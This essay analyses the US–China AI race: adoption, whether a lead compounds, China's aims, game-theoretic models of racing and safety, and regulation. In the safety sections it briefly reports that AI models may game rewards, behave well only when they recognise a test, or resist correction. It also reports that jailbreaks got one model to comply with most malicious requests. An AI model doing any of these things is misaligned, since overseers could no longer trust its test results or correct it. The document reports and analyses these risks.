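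Ding's theory is good news for the United States if his figures still hold. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he reported that over 85% of US firms had adopted cloud computing in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. In 2020, fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese firms had started projects that used data-based predictions to improve their business. He thinks Washington tries too hard to stop inventions from leaking abroad and should do more to spread AI at home. The data are old for a fast-moving subject, but Ding was still making the general argument in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

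Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND are more worried about US adoption. They divide the competition into five races:

- to innovate
- to bring AI into the national security agencies
- to bring it into the economy
- to supply the world's AI infrastructure
- a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should try to avoid

Kahl and Mitre argue in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that the United States has a narrow lead in innovation but a weaker position in the other four areas. US security agencies buy slowly and do not get early access to the latest models. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and its suppliers are moving into developing countries that American investors neglect.

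Kahl and Mitre look at different parts of the economy than Ding does, which is why they seem to contradict him on which country adopts technology faster. A country can lead the world in robot installations while most of its small firms barely use digital tools. Kahl and Mitre also want the United States to keep its lead in innovation, but they argue against relying on it.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the US and China. AGI could boost economic growth, give one country more influence over the world's information, create new military capabilities, escape human control, or cause political upheaval. Losing control of AGI would presumably weaken the country that built it, and upheaval could too. Stokes concludes that AGI would not "automatically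 convert" to dominance, because it would have to perform valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

Stokes distinguishes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. The case for a lead mainly concerns the third phase, so the value of the lead depends on how long that phase lasts. If it lasted six months, the armed forces would have little time to buy anything new. Stokes adds that if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved, the phases may blur together and leaders might not know which one they are in.

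A good reply to Ding is that AI, unlike electric motors, can help to design better versions of itself. And if AI could replace workers instead of assisting them, a country would not have to train as many engineers to use it, which is the slow step in Ding's account. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether a leader with AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. This would require growth to keep accelerating and other countries not to intervene. Ding's historical cases cannot rule it out, because none involved a technology that did its own research.

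### Whether the lead compounds

Suppose a US laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and AI then doubles the US laboratory's research speed while the Chinese laboratory continues at the old speed. Over the next year, the US laboratory makes 24 months of progress, measured at the old rate, and the Chinese one makes 12. The lead grows to 6 + 24 − 12 = 18 months of old-rate progress. If the Chinese laboratory can copy enough to keep pace, both make 24 months of progress and the lead stays at six months.

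More generally, let the leader work at *a* times the old speed, and let the follower obtain a share *c* of the speed-up. After *t* months the lead is

6 + (1 − c)(a − 1)t.

The table shows the result after a year if the leader's speed doubles.

| Share of the speed-up that the follower obtains (c) | Lead in months of old-rate progress | Lag by release date, in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 9 |
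| Half | 12 | 6 |
| Three-quarters | 9 | 4.5 |
| All | 6 | 3 |

The last column gives the time since the leader reached the follower's present level, which is the lag an evaluator would measure. If the follower gets the whole speed-up, this lag halves even though the lead in ability has not changed.

The follower can also speed up without copying anything. If better models make research faster, the Chinese laboratory will speed up once its own models reach the level that sped up the American one. In this example that takes six months, after which both laboratories work at double speed and the lead stays at 12 months of progress at the old rate. For the lead to keep growing, the leader's research would have to keep accelerating, or the follower would have to be short of something else. Anthropic thinks the follower would be short of compute, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments.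 It cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

Most of the dispute depends on the share that the follower obtains (*c*). In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at a human pace however fast the leader moves. In the commenter's example, if the leader progressed at 100 times the normal speed and its rival needed a year to copy each product, the rival would always be a century of normal progress behind.

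This is convincing for products and know-how but much less so for AI models. A thief who copies a model's weights gets all the progress in them at once. Aschenbrenner worried in 2024 that poor security made it "trivial" for China to infiltrate US laboratories. China could steal an automated AI researcher and start its own rapid cycle of self-improvement, perhaps with less caution. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, and that they use US models to speed up their own research. Both accounts imply that rivals can now copy quite a lot.

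Other analysts take copying seriously. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, obtaining the results through espionage and putting them to better use.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, modelled a contest between two economies. One part of the model is a number λ that says whether the technology gap tends to close (λ below zero) or to widen by itself (λ above zero). For the case in which only the leader has automated AI research, Sytsma estimated it as

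λ = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4.

Here *m* is the speed-up from automated research, *s* is the share of software progress that matters for the overall quality of technology, and θ is the share of the speed-up that remains as a gap after copying, like 1 − c in the example above. The 1.4 is the recent yearly growth rate of AI software on a logarithmic scale. Sytsma assumed a fourfold speed-up, with *s* at one half and θ at one quarter, which gives a λ of about 0.5. If nothing else affected the gap, it would double on the logarithmic scale in about 16 months, or in about four years with a twofold speed-up.

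The two economies converged in only about 20% of Sytsma's thousands of simulations. The other 80% is not the chance of dominance, because in many of those runs the leader ended up only about 30% richer after 20 years. The results also depend on λ, since the gap widens by itself when λ is above zero. Sytsma drew λ evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so this happened in five-eighths of the runs by assumption. Some runs ended with a hundredfold gap in income, and λ was above zero in 96% of those.

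Extending the head start from three months to 24 hardly changed how often the economies converged. But when investment responded quickly, the longer head start raised the share of runs that ended with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%. In this model, a longer lead magnifies an advantage that is already compounding but does not start the compounding. This counts against the expectation that a 12-to-24-month lead is enough in itself. The model also assumes that AI can replace any worker and stays under control, and both assumptions favour the leader.

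The evidence from late 2026 is more informative about the leader's speed than about copying. METR found that progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which matches the doubling in the example. But METR studied one US company, so its result does not show how fast Chinese laboratories are moving.

The measured lags between US and Chinese AI give only indirect and conflicting evidence about how much of any AI-driven research speed-up reaches Chinese laboratories. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities fell from about eight months to five and a half. If US research speed doubled, that fall would mean Chinese laboratories obtained most of the speed-up. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, which would mean they obtained a smaller share. Both estimates leave out unreleased models. It is reasonable to believe that AI is now speeding up US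 research, but a single doubling would not produce a runaway lead, and nobody has shown that the speed-up is staying in the United States.

### An authoritarian leader

Anthropic argues that the need for people to carry out surveillance and repression has always limited authoritarian rule, and that AI could remove this limit. Aschenbrenner imagines police and soldiers replaced by robots that obey one leader perfectly, which would make coups and uprisings impossible and could make a dictatorship permanent. He says he wants free societies to lead because they can discover and correct their mistakes, not simply because he thinks American values are better.

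A US lead would do little about repression inside China. The security services in Xinjiang built their surveillance system with facial recognition and biometric data, and a model a year behind the frontier may be good enough to extend it. The argument for keeping a US lead is stronger when it is about what China could do to other countries with a decisive advantage.

Critics also worry about what an American winner would do. Mateusz warns that winning the race could concentrate power in a small group of officials and AI developers, and so erode the democracy the race was meant to protect. Fearon thinks that if AI really gave its owner almost unlimited power, no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

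Parity would also prevent a Chinese monopoly, so the danger of one does not by itself justify US supremacy. Supporters of supremacy also have to show that parity would not last. Aschenbrenner argues that it would not, because he thinks both countries would be too tempted to break any agreement and race ahead. Supporters of a limited lead can rely on a weaker claim. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the blog Noahpinion in August 2026, recommends extending the US lead to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. The lead does not have to compound to bring these benefits, but the United States has to use the time for safety work and diplomacy.

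## What China is trying to achieve with AI

China's government openly wants to lead the world in AI, but its published plans do not make AGI the main goal. US officials and executives often treat leading in AI and building AGI as the same ambition, which is why people who have read the same Chinese documents can disagree about whether there is a race.

### The official plans

In its 2017 plan, the State Council wanted to build China's "first-mover advantage". DigiChina's translation gives targets for three dates:

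| Year | Goal | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Be the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

The planners hoped that by 2030 industries related to AI would be about ten times the size of the AI industry itself. They also wanted AI to strengthen national defence, and they admitted that China lacked high-end chips, core algorithms and major original theoretical results. They wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT was released, so it is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI but poor evidence about whether it is racing to build AGI.

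Premier Li Qiang announced the "AI Plus" initiative in March 2024, according to *China's AI Ambitions and U.S. Competition* (2025) by the American Foreign Policy Council (AFPC), a Washington think tank. The State Council followed in 2025 with a blueprint covering six areas: science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation (listed in translator David Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the blueprint never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. AFPC cites a projection that China will have over 100 million fewer people by 2050.

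The science part of the AI+ programme includes automated research and engineering. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic expect a lead in AI to compound once AI research is automated, so a programme meant for factories and laboratories in general could also help China develop frontier AI.

China's current five-year plan, published in March 2026, mentions general AI. In Transformer's translation, the plan says China will "explore development paths" for it, which is more cautious than the targets with deadlines that China set in 2017. The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" than to the human-level machine that Americans usually mean by AGI, so a translator's choice of words can make the government look more or less interested in AGI than it is.

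In his August 2026 study for CNAS, Stokes considered four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concluded that the truth was a messy mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and Stokes thinks it may never be.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "most dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, argues that the US–China race began largely as a Western story. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, he writes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a book chapter quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). In the strong version of the story, the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage over all others. Ó hÉigeartaigh finds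 almost nobody outside the West promoting that version.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about China's aims, and he does not deny that AI could one day give whoever leads in it a lasting advantage. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), he and the researcher Kristy Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They concluded that the real race to AGI was between US companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

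Transformer's history of the story includes two examples from US tech executives. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report it cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company could not keep up without billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would put US companies behind Chinese ones.

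Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could become true if each government speeds up out of fear of the other. He also worries that the two governments may have very different ideas of what is at stake, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed about how destructive the bomb was.

The argument is persuasive about AGI but has some weaknesses. A company can profit from a correct warning, so the lobbying is not evidence about China. Transformer itself traces American fears to the State Council's 2017 plan, so the story began with a real Chinese ambition to lead. Transformer is also not an independent source, since it based much of the article on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

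The wider academic debate is divided in the same way. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, found that the Cold War framing comes largely from officials and commentators who see AI as key to national security. Critics reply that this framing exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors.

### The evidence for a race

In his AFPC paper, Walker Robinson says he thinks China's efforts serve one major goal, to surpass the United States in AI. He cites a 2018 speech in which President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2024 Xi called for self-reliance in science and technology.

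Xi's ambition is on record, but the specific aim of beating the United States is Robinson's inference. The inference is fair, because China cannot lead the world without overtaking the United States. But China could do that through factories, robots and exports without ever building the best model.

The evidence on China's military aims is stronger. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* lists three overlapping phases of modernisation in Chinese military doctrine: mechanisation, "informatization" and "intelligentization". Informatization means using information technology to improve command and precision strikes. Intelligentization means using AI and other advanced technologies for defence, and in 2017 Xi told the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to speed it up. According to Robinson, PLA strategists expect autonomous systems to dominate future wars, with very little human intervention.

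Robinson also cites an analysis of 119 AI contracts that the Chinese army, navy and air force awarded between April and November 2020. Autonomous vehicles made up about 38% of them, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance about 17%. These figures are old, but Anthropic reported that the PLA has more recently bought DeepSeek models for drone swarms, which fits the same pattern.

The contracts show that the PLA wants useful AI and will buy it from commercial developers, but not that it is waiting for AGI. An army that uses an open-weight model to coordinate drones is seeking a military advantage from existing technology. That is a serious problem for US planners whether or not China is racing to build frontier AI.

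Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes an industry that talks about AGI less than its American counterpart, with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. But Chinese companies have much less to spend. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion when Transformer published a history of the company, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The four biggest US cloud companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for a single year.

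Low spending may reflect a shortage of money and chips as much as a different goal. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have so few advanced chips. If the chip shortage is the main reason, they might behave more like American laboratories once they had more chips.

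When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government made companies get approval before buying it, according to Graylin in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Nvidia had sold none to China by the spring of 2026. China's government also pressed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them.

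A government desperate to reach AGI first would probably have taken the H200s. China's government seems to have preferred slower progress now to dependence on a US supplier later. This suggests that Chinese leaders do not expect the next year or two to decide everything, but it does not rule out a race, because a country that expected a long one might make the same choice.

### How Chen Yixin describes the US lead

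In a September 2026 article, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the "main arena" of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between major powers, in Cowhig's translation. Chen heads the country's main intelligence and secret police service. The article appeared in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's magazine, on 13 September, eleven days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington.

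*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six risks. The first was that "hostile forces" could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power by using AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. The others were cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls, the use of algorithms in decisions about governing society, and military AI.

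Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find vulnerabilities and write malware. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find many flaws and carry out complex attacks automatically, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he did not discuss China's own cyber operations.

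Chen also warned that countries with an advantage in AI might use national security as a reason to impose technology controls, monopolise standards and build closed systems, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر* reports his view that the recent war between the United States and Iran showed that AI had become central to armed conflict and that the more technologically advanced side had the advantage. He therefore called for China to become independent in key technologies, including advanced chips.

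Chen's concern predates Mythos. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reported that in September 2025 he accused certain countries of exploiting their first-mover advantage in cyberspace. In April 2026 he wrote about military AI in the party journal *Qiushi*. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) interpreted the article as a sign that China's government feared a shift in the balance of power.

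Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, said in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) that China was approaching the Washington talks with rivalry in mind and did not see AI safety as a shared humanitarian mission. That is a reasonable reading of Chen, but his job as minister of state security is to look for foreign threats. A day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator published guidance that named "loss of control" of AI as a core risk, which Chen had not mentioned.

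Chen's article weakens the idea that only Americans see AI as a race. He sees a contest between major powers in which the United States is ahead and dangerous. But he proposes party control, tighter supervision, self-reliance and practical applications as remedies, which differ greatly from the rush to superintelligence that Aschenbrenner envisions.

### Parity, leadership or a different order

Chinese officials call for different things at home and abroad. At home they call for leadership, as in the 2030 target, or for "the initiative", a favourite phrase of Xi's that Chen repeated. Having the initiative could mean being ahead of every other country or just not depending on any of them.

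Abroad, Chinese officials call for a different international order for AI. Chen called AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up. In 2023, China's foreign ministry had similarly called for equal rights for all countries in AI and a larger role for developing countries in writing the rules. Robinson connects this to China's older principle of "cyber sovereignty", under which each state governs technology within its borders as it sees fit. Such an order would suit China while it is behind, because it would make it harder for the United States to withhold technology. China might find it less attractive if it took the lead, since the State Council sought a first-mover advantage for China eight years before Chen complained about other countries using theirs.

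Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, made a clearer call for parity. He likened Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China needed its own equivalent, according to OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. Zhou sells cybersecurity, so he has an obvious commercial interest in the project.

China's call for "the initiative" does not rule out seeking a decisive advantage, so it falls short of calling for parity. China's 2030 target is also incompatible with US supremacy. A limited US lead in frontier models fits China's stated plans better, because a government that prioritises wide use and self-reliance can accept slightly weaker models for a while.

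### How to tell the two strategies apart

The targets, the contracts and Chen's warnings are all on record. What Xi and the people around him privately believe about AGI is not, so both Robinson and Ó hÉigeartaigh have to infer it. Some kinds of behaviour would help to settle the matter:

| Evidence | A state racing to the frontier | A state seeking wide use and self-reliance | On record |
|---|---|---|---|
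| Computing power | Concentrates chips in a few laboratories | Spreads them across many firms | No concerted move to centralise, according to Transformer |
| Foreign chips | Buys all it can get | Limits purchases to help its own chipmakers | Approval rule for the H200, according to Graylin |
| Official targets | Dates and budgets for general AI | Targets for adoption and output | Output targets, and general AI only as something to "explore" |
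| Best models | Kept secret | Released widely | Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 |
| Leading researchers | Restricted and drawn into state projects | Mostly left with their companies | Reported warnings against travel to the United States, according to Amadori and colleagues |

The chip purchases are the strongest evidence of what the government wants, because turning down good chips means giving up something valuable. The open release of models is weaker evidence. Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping US companies build technology businesses in China, thinks Chinese laboratories publish their models for commercial reasons and not on government orders. The travel warnings could fit either strategy, since officials reportedly feared that the United States might detain AI leaders or press them for secrets.

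China's government could also be running a secret AGI project, but one large enough to matter would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide completely. CNAS sensibly recommends that the United States track both.

On the present evidence, China is competing hard to get AI widely used, to develop military applications and to become independent of US suppliers, but it is not making an all-out effort to reach AGI first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion but warn that the United States could provoke China into racing. Chinese laboratories are already within months of the best public US models, so China would start such a race close behind.

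## How racing affects the safety of AI development

A developer can release a model sooner by doing less safety work, such as testing for dangerous abilities or checking that the model pursues the goals its developers intended. The developer keeps most of the reward for being first, but if the model causes a disaster, its rivals and everyone else suffer too. Competitors may therefore take risks that none of them would take without rivals, even if they all understand the danger.

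### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this reasoning as a game in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first and wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

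A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the follower might then overtake it by taking fewer precautions. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower has to go just below s − Δ to win, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

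(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

"Racing to the Precipice" models AI development as a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, Δ is the leader's capability lead over the second team, and e is the enmity between teams, which runs from 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities and Δ is less than e, the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. Once Δ is as large as e, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

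| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster at e = 1 | At e = 0.5 | At e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. If full safety work took six months, a leader would need a six-month lead to finish it against a rival with an enmity of 1, and a three-month lead if the enmity were 0.5. Halving the enmity therefore has the same effect as doubling the lead.

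### What the rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A low µ means capability matters little compared with willingness to take risks. The table gives their formulas for two teams, valid for low µ, and the results for µ = 0.5.

| Capabilities each team knows | Chance of disaster | At e = 1 | At e = 0.5 |
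|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − µ/(2e) | 75% | 50% |
| Its own | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) | 83% | 78% |
| Both teams' | 1 − µ/(3e) | 83% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when the teams know nothing, because a team that does not know its own capability cannot tell that it is weak or that the race is close. Once each team knows its own capability, also learning its rival's capability does not change the risk at e = 1 and reduces it at e = 0.5.

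The game assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their version, a state whose performance is better by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a performance gap of 0.2, the better state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Telling the rivals about each other's capabilities has two opposite effects, because they compete less if they turn out to be far apart and cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. Openness is the safer policy overall unless the race is very decisive. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

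Openness also helps if rivals can react to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the best AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Both firms race if the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, US laboratories make mutual restraint harder by keeping months of progress unreleased.

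A follower may also be more dangerous than the original game implies, because in that game the follower never wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a capable and very hostile follower will gamble on a risky technology, while a weak or only moderately hostile one will wait. It also found that the shared risk falls if the capable, very hostile follower catches up. By this account, a small lead over a strong and hostile rival could be worse than no lead.

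There is little evidence of how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but raised their risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the preregistered hypothesis, players chose unsafe development no less often at 90% than at 60%.

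Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and they also tended to be less careful when they fell behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was robust, but the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt both sides. The experiment weakly supports the idea that a comfortable lead makes people careful, and gives somewhat better support to the idea that one side's recklessness encourages the other's.

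### Being overtaken and losing control

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could lead to war, or humans could lose control of the AI.

They argue that at most one country can win the race, and that it might not be the United States, especially if American racing provokes China into competing harder.

Losing control of an AI system would hurt the winner of the race as much as the loser. Developers train models by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they often cannot tell why a model behaves as it does. It may have learned to get the reward in a way nobody intended, or it may behave well only when it recognises a test. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction, and people might be unable to stop it. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of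 AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more, though this measures researchers' concern rather than the risk itself.

Racing would leave less time to solve safety problems and would draw money and people away from safety research. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. With several competitors, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody.

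How much racing matters for safety depends on how likely loss of control is. People who think superintelligence will be easy to control, or is very far off, will see little added risk in racing, but anyone who thinks there is even a 10% chance of catastrophe has to count it as a defeat if the US wins with a system it can't control.

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share its safety research with China even if China offers nothing in return, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The proposal is sensible, but Stafford and colleagues found that rivals may respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, which could cancel some or all of the benefit.

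### The race as an argument against regulation

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The ban never became law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats it as the high point of the "Regulation Sacrifice", the paper's term for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. The belief depends on three assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers down a lot, and that the speed gained is worth more to national security than the safety lost.

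Abiri rejects all three, with arguments of uneven quality. He disputes that a lead would last by citing the performance gap between US and Chinese systems, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But percentage gaps shrink when both countries' models approach the maximum score on a test, and measurements from 2026 still show a lag of several months. He also argues that good regulation can encourage innovation, but much of the research he relies on is about environmental rules, and AI may be different.

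Safety testing probably would not erase the United States' lead. A two-week delay for each US model, like Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3, would use up about a twelfth of a six-month lead, and researchers could work on the next model in the meantime. A limit on training itself would reduce the lead far more.

Abiri answers the third assumption by arguing that deregulation would itself create security threats, because it would remove checks that make cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons harder to produce. This is his best argument, because safeguards against those threats protect the United States whichever country has the better models.

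Transformer traced which companies promoted the race framing and what they wanted:

- The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements about the race and opposed a patchwork of state laws.
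- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including in a request for looser copyright limits on training data.
- Palantir and Scale AI called for more military spending on AI. Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

The race framing can also support opposite policies. Anthropic uses it to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" for US AI companies because it brings them government patronage.

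This research shows that companies had a motive and lobbied hard, but it does not show that the framing won the contracts or defeated any law. Palantir might have sold its software to the Pentagon anyway. Transformer is also connected to the dispute through its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has close links with Anthropic and financed two of the research organisations that helped to shape the Biden administration's policy on China.

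There is some evidence that framing AI as a race weakens support for safety in China. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that the Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted guardrails. This is only one person's account, but it is consistent with the models, in which greater hostility makes both sides less careful.

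### The case for a comfortable lead

The best answer to these critics is that the danger comes from a close race. Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. A leader that is well ahead has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner similarly wants the United States to "cash in" part of a healthy lead by doing extra safety work when AI is improving fastest. The formula Δ/e supports both arguments. The winner's precautions determine the risk, so it also matters who wins, and supporters of a US lead think that American laboratories are more careful.

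Their evidence for that comes mainly from 2025 and early 2026. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for US models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to CBRN weapons far less often than US frontier models did. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so users can remove their safeguards.

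These differences are large, but the figures have limits. The count of laboratories covers only published results, and some laboratories may have run tests without publishing the results. Anthropic gives no matching count for US companies to compare with its Chinese competitors. The 94% figure is for one model and one technique. It also measures protection against misuse, so it is weak evidence of whether Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of an AI.

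Other sources partly support Anthropic. No Chinese company was in the top three of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), although its reviewers praised several practices that Chinese regulation requires. China has binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as legal compliance, and that the authorities worry mostly about information security and political content. Several interviewees said that US chip restrictions leave less computing power for safety tests. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because testing and research use the same chips.

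Chinese practice is also changing. In February 2026 a state-backed testing body added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Concordia also monitors models from 15 leading developers, including American and Chinese ones, and its report for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Few independent groups test Chinese models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that some Chinese models behave differently when they recognise a test, as some US models do. Good scores may therefore be misleading in both countries.

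US companies publish more, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that their safety frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions.

It seems that Chinese developers have published less safety testing and that some of their models have been much easier to misuse. This does not settle whether the United States would use a larger lead to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes it would, even though the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. Trump's refusal to slow AI development supports their objection.

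### A large lead, an agreement or neither

The original model implies that a large lead is desirable if someone can get one safely. However, it treats the lead as given, leaving out what a country does to obtain it. For example, if the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2. If tougher policies double both the lead and the enmity, the safety level is still 0.2.

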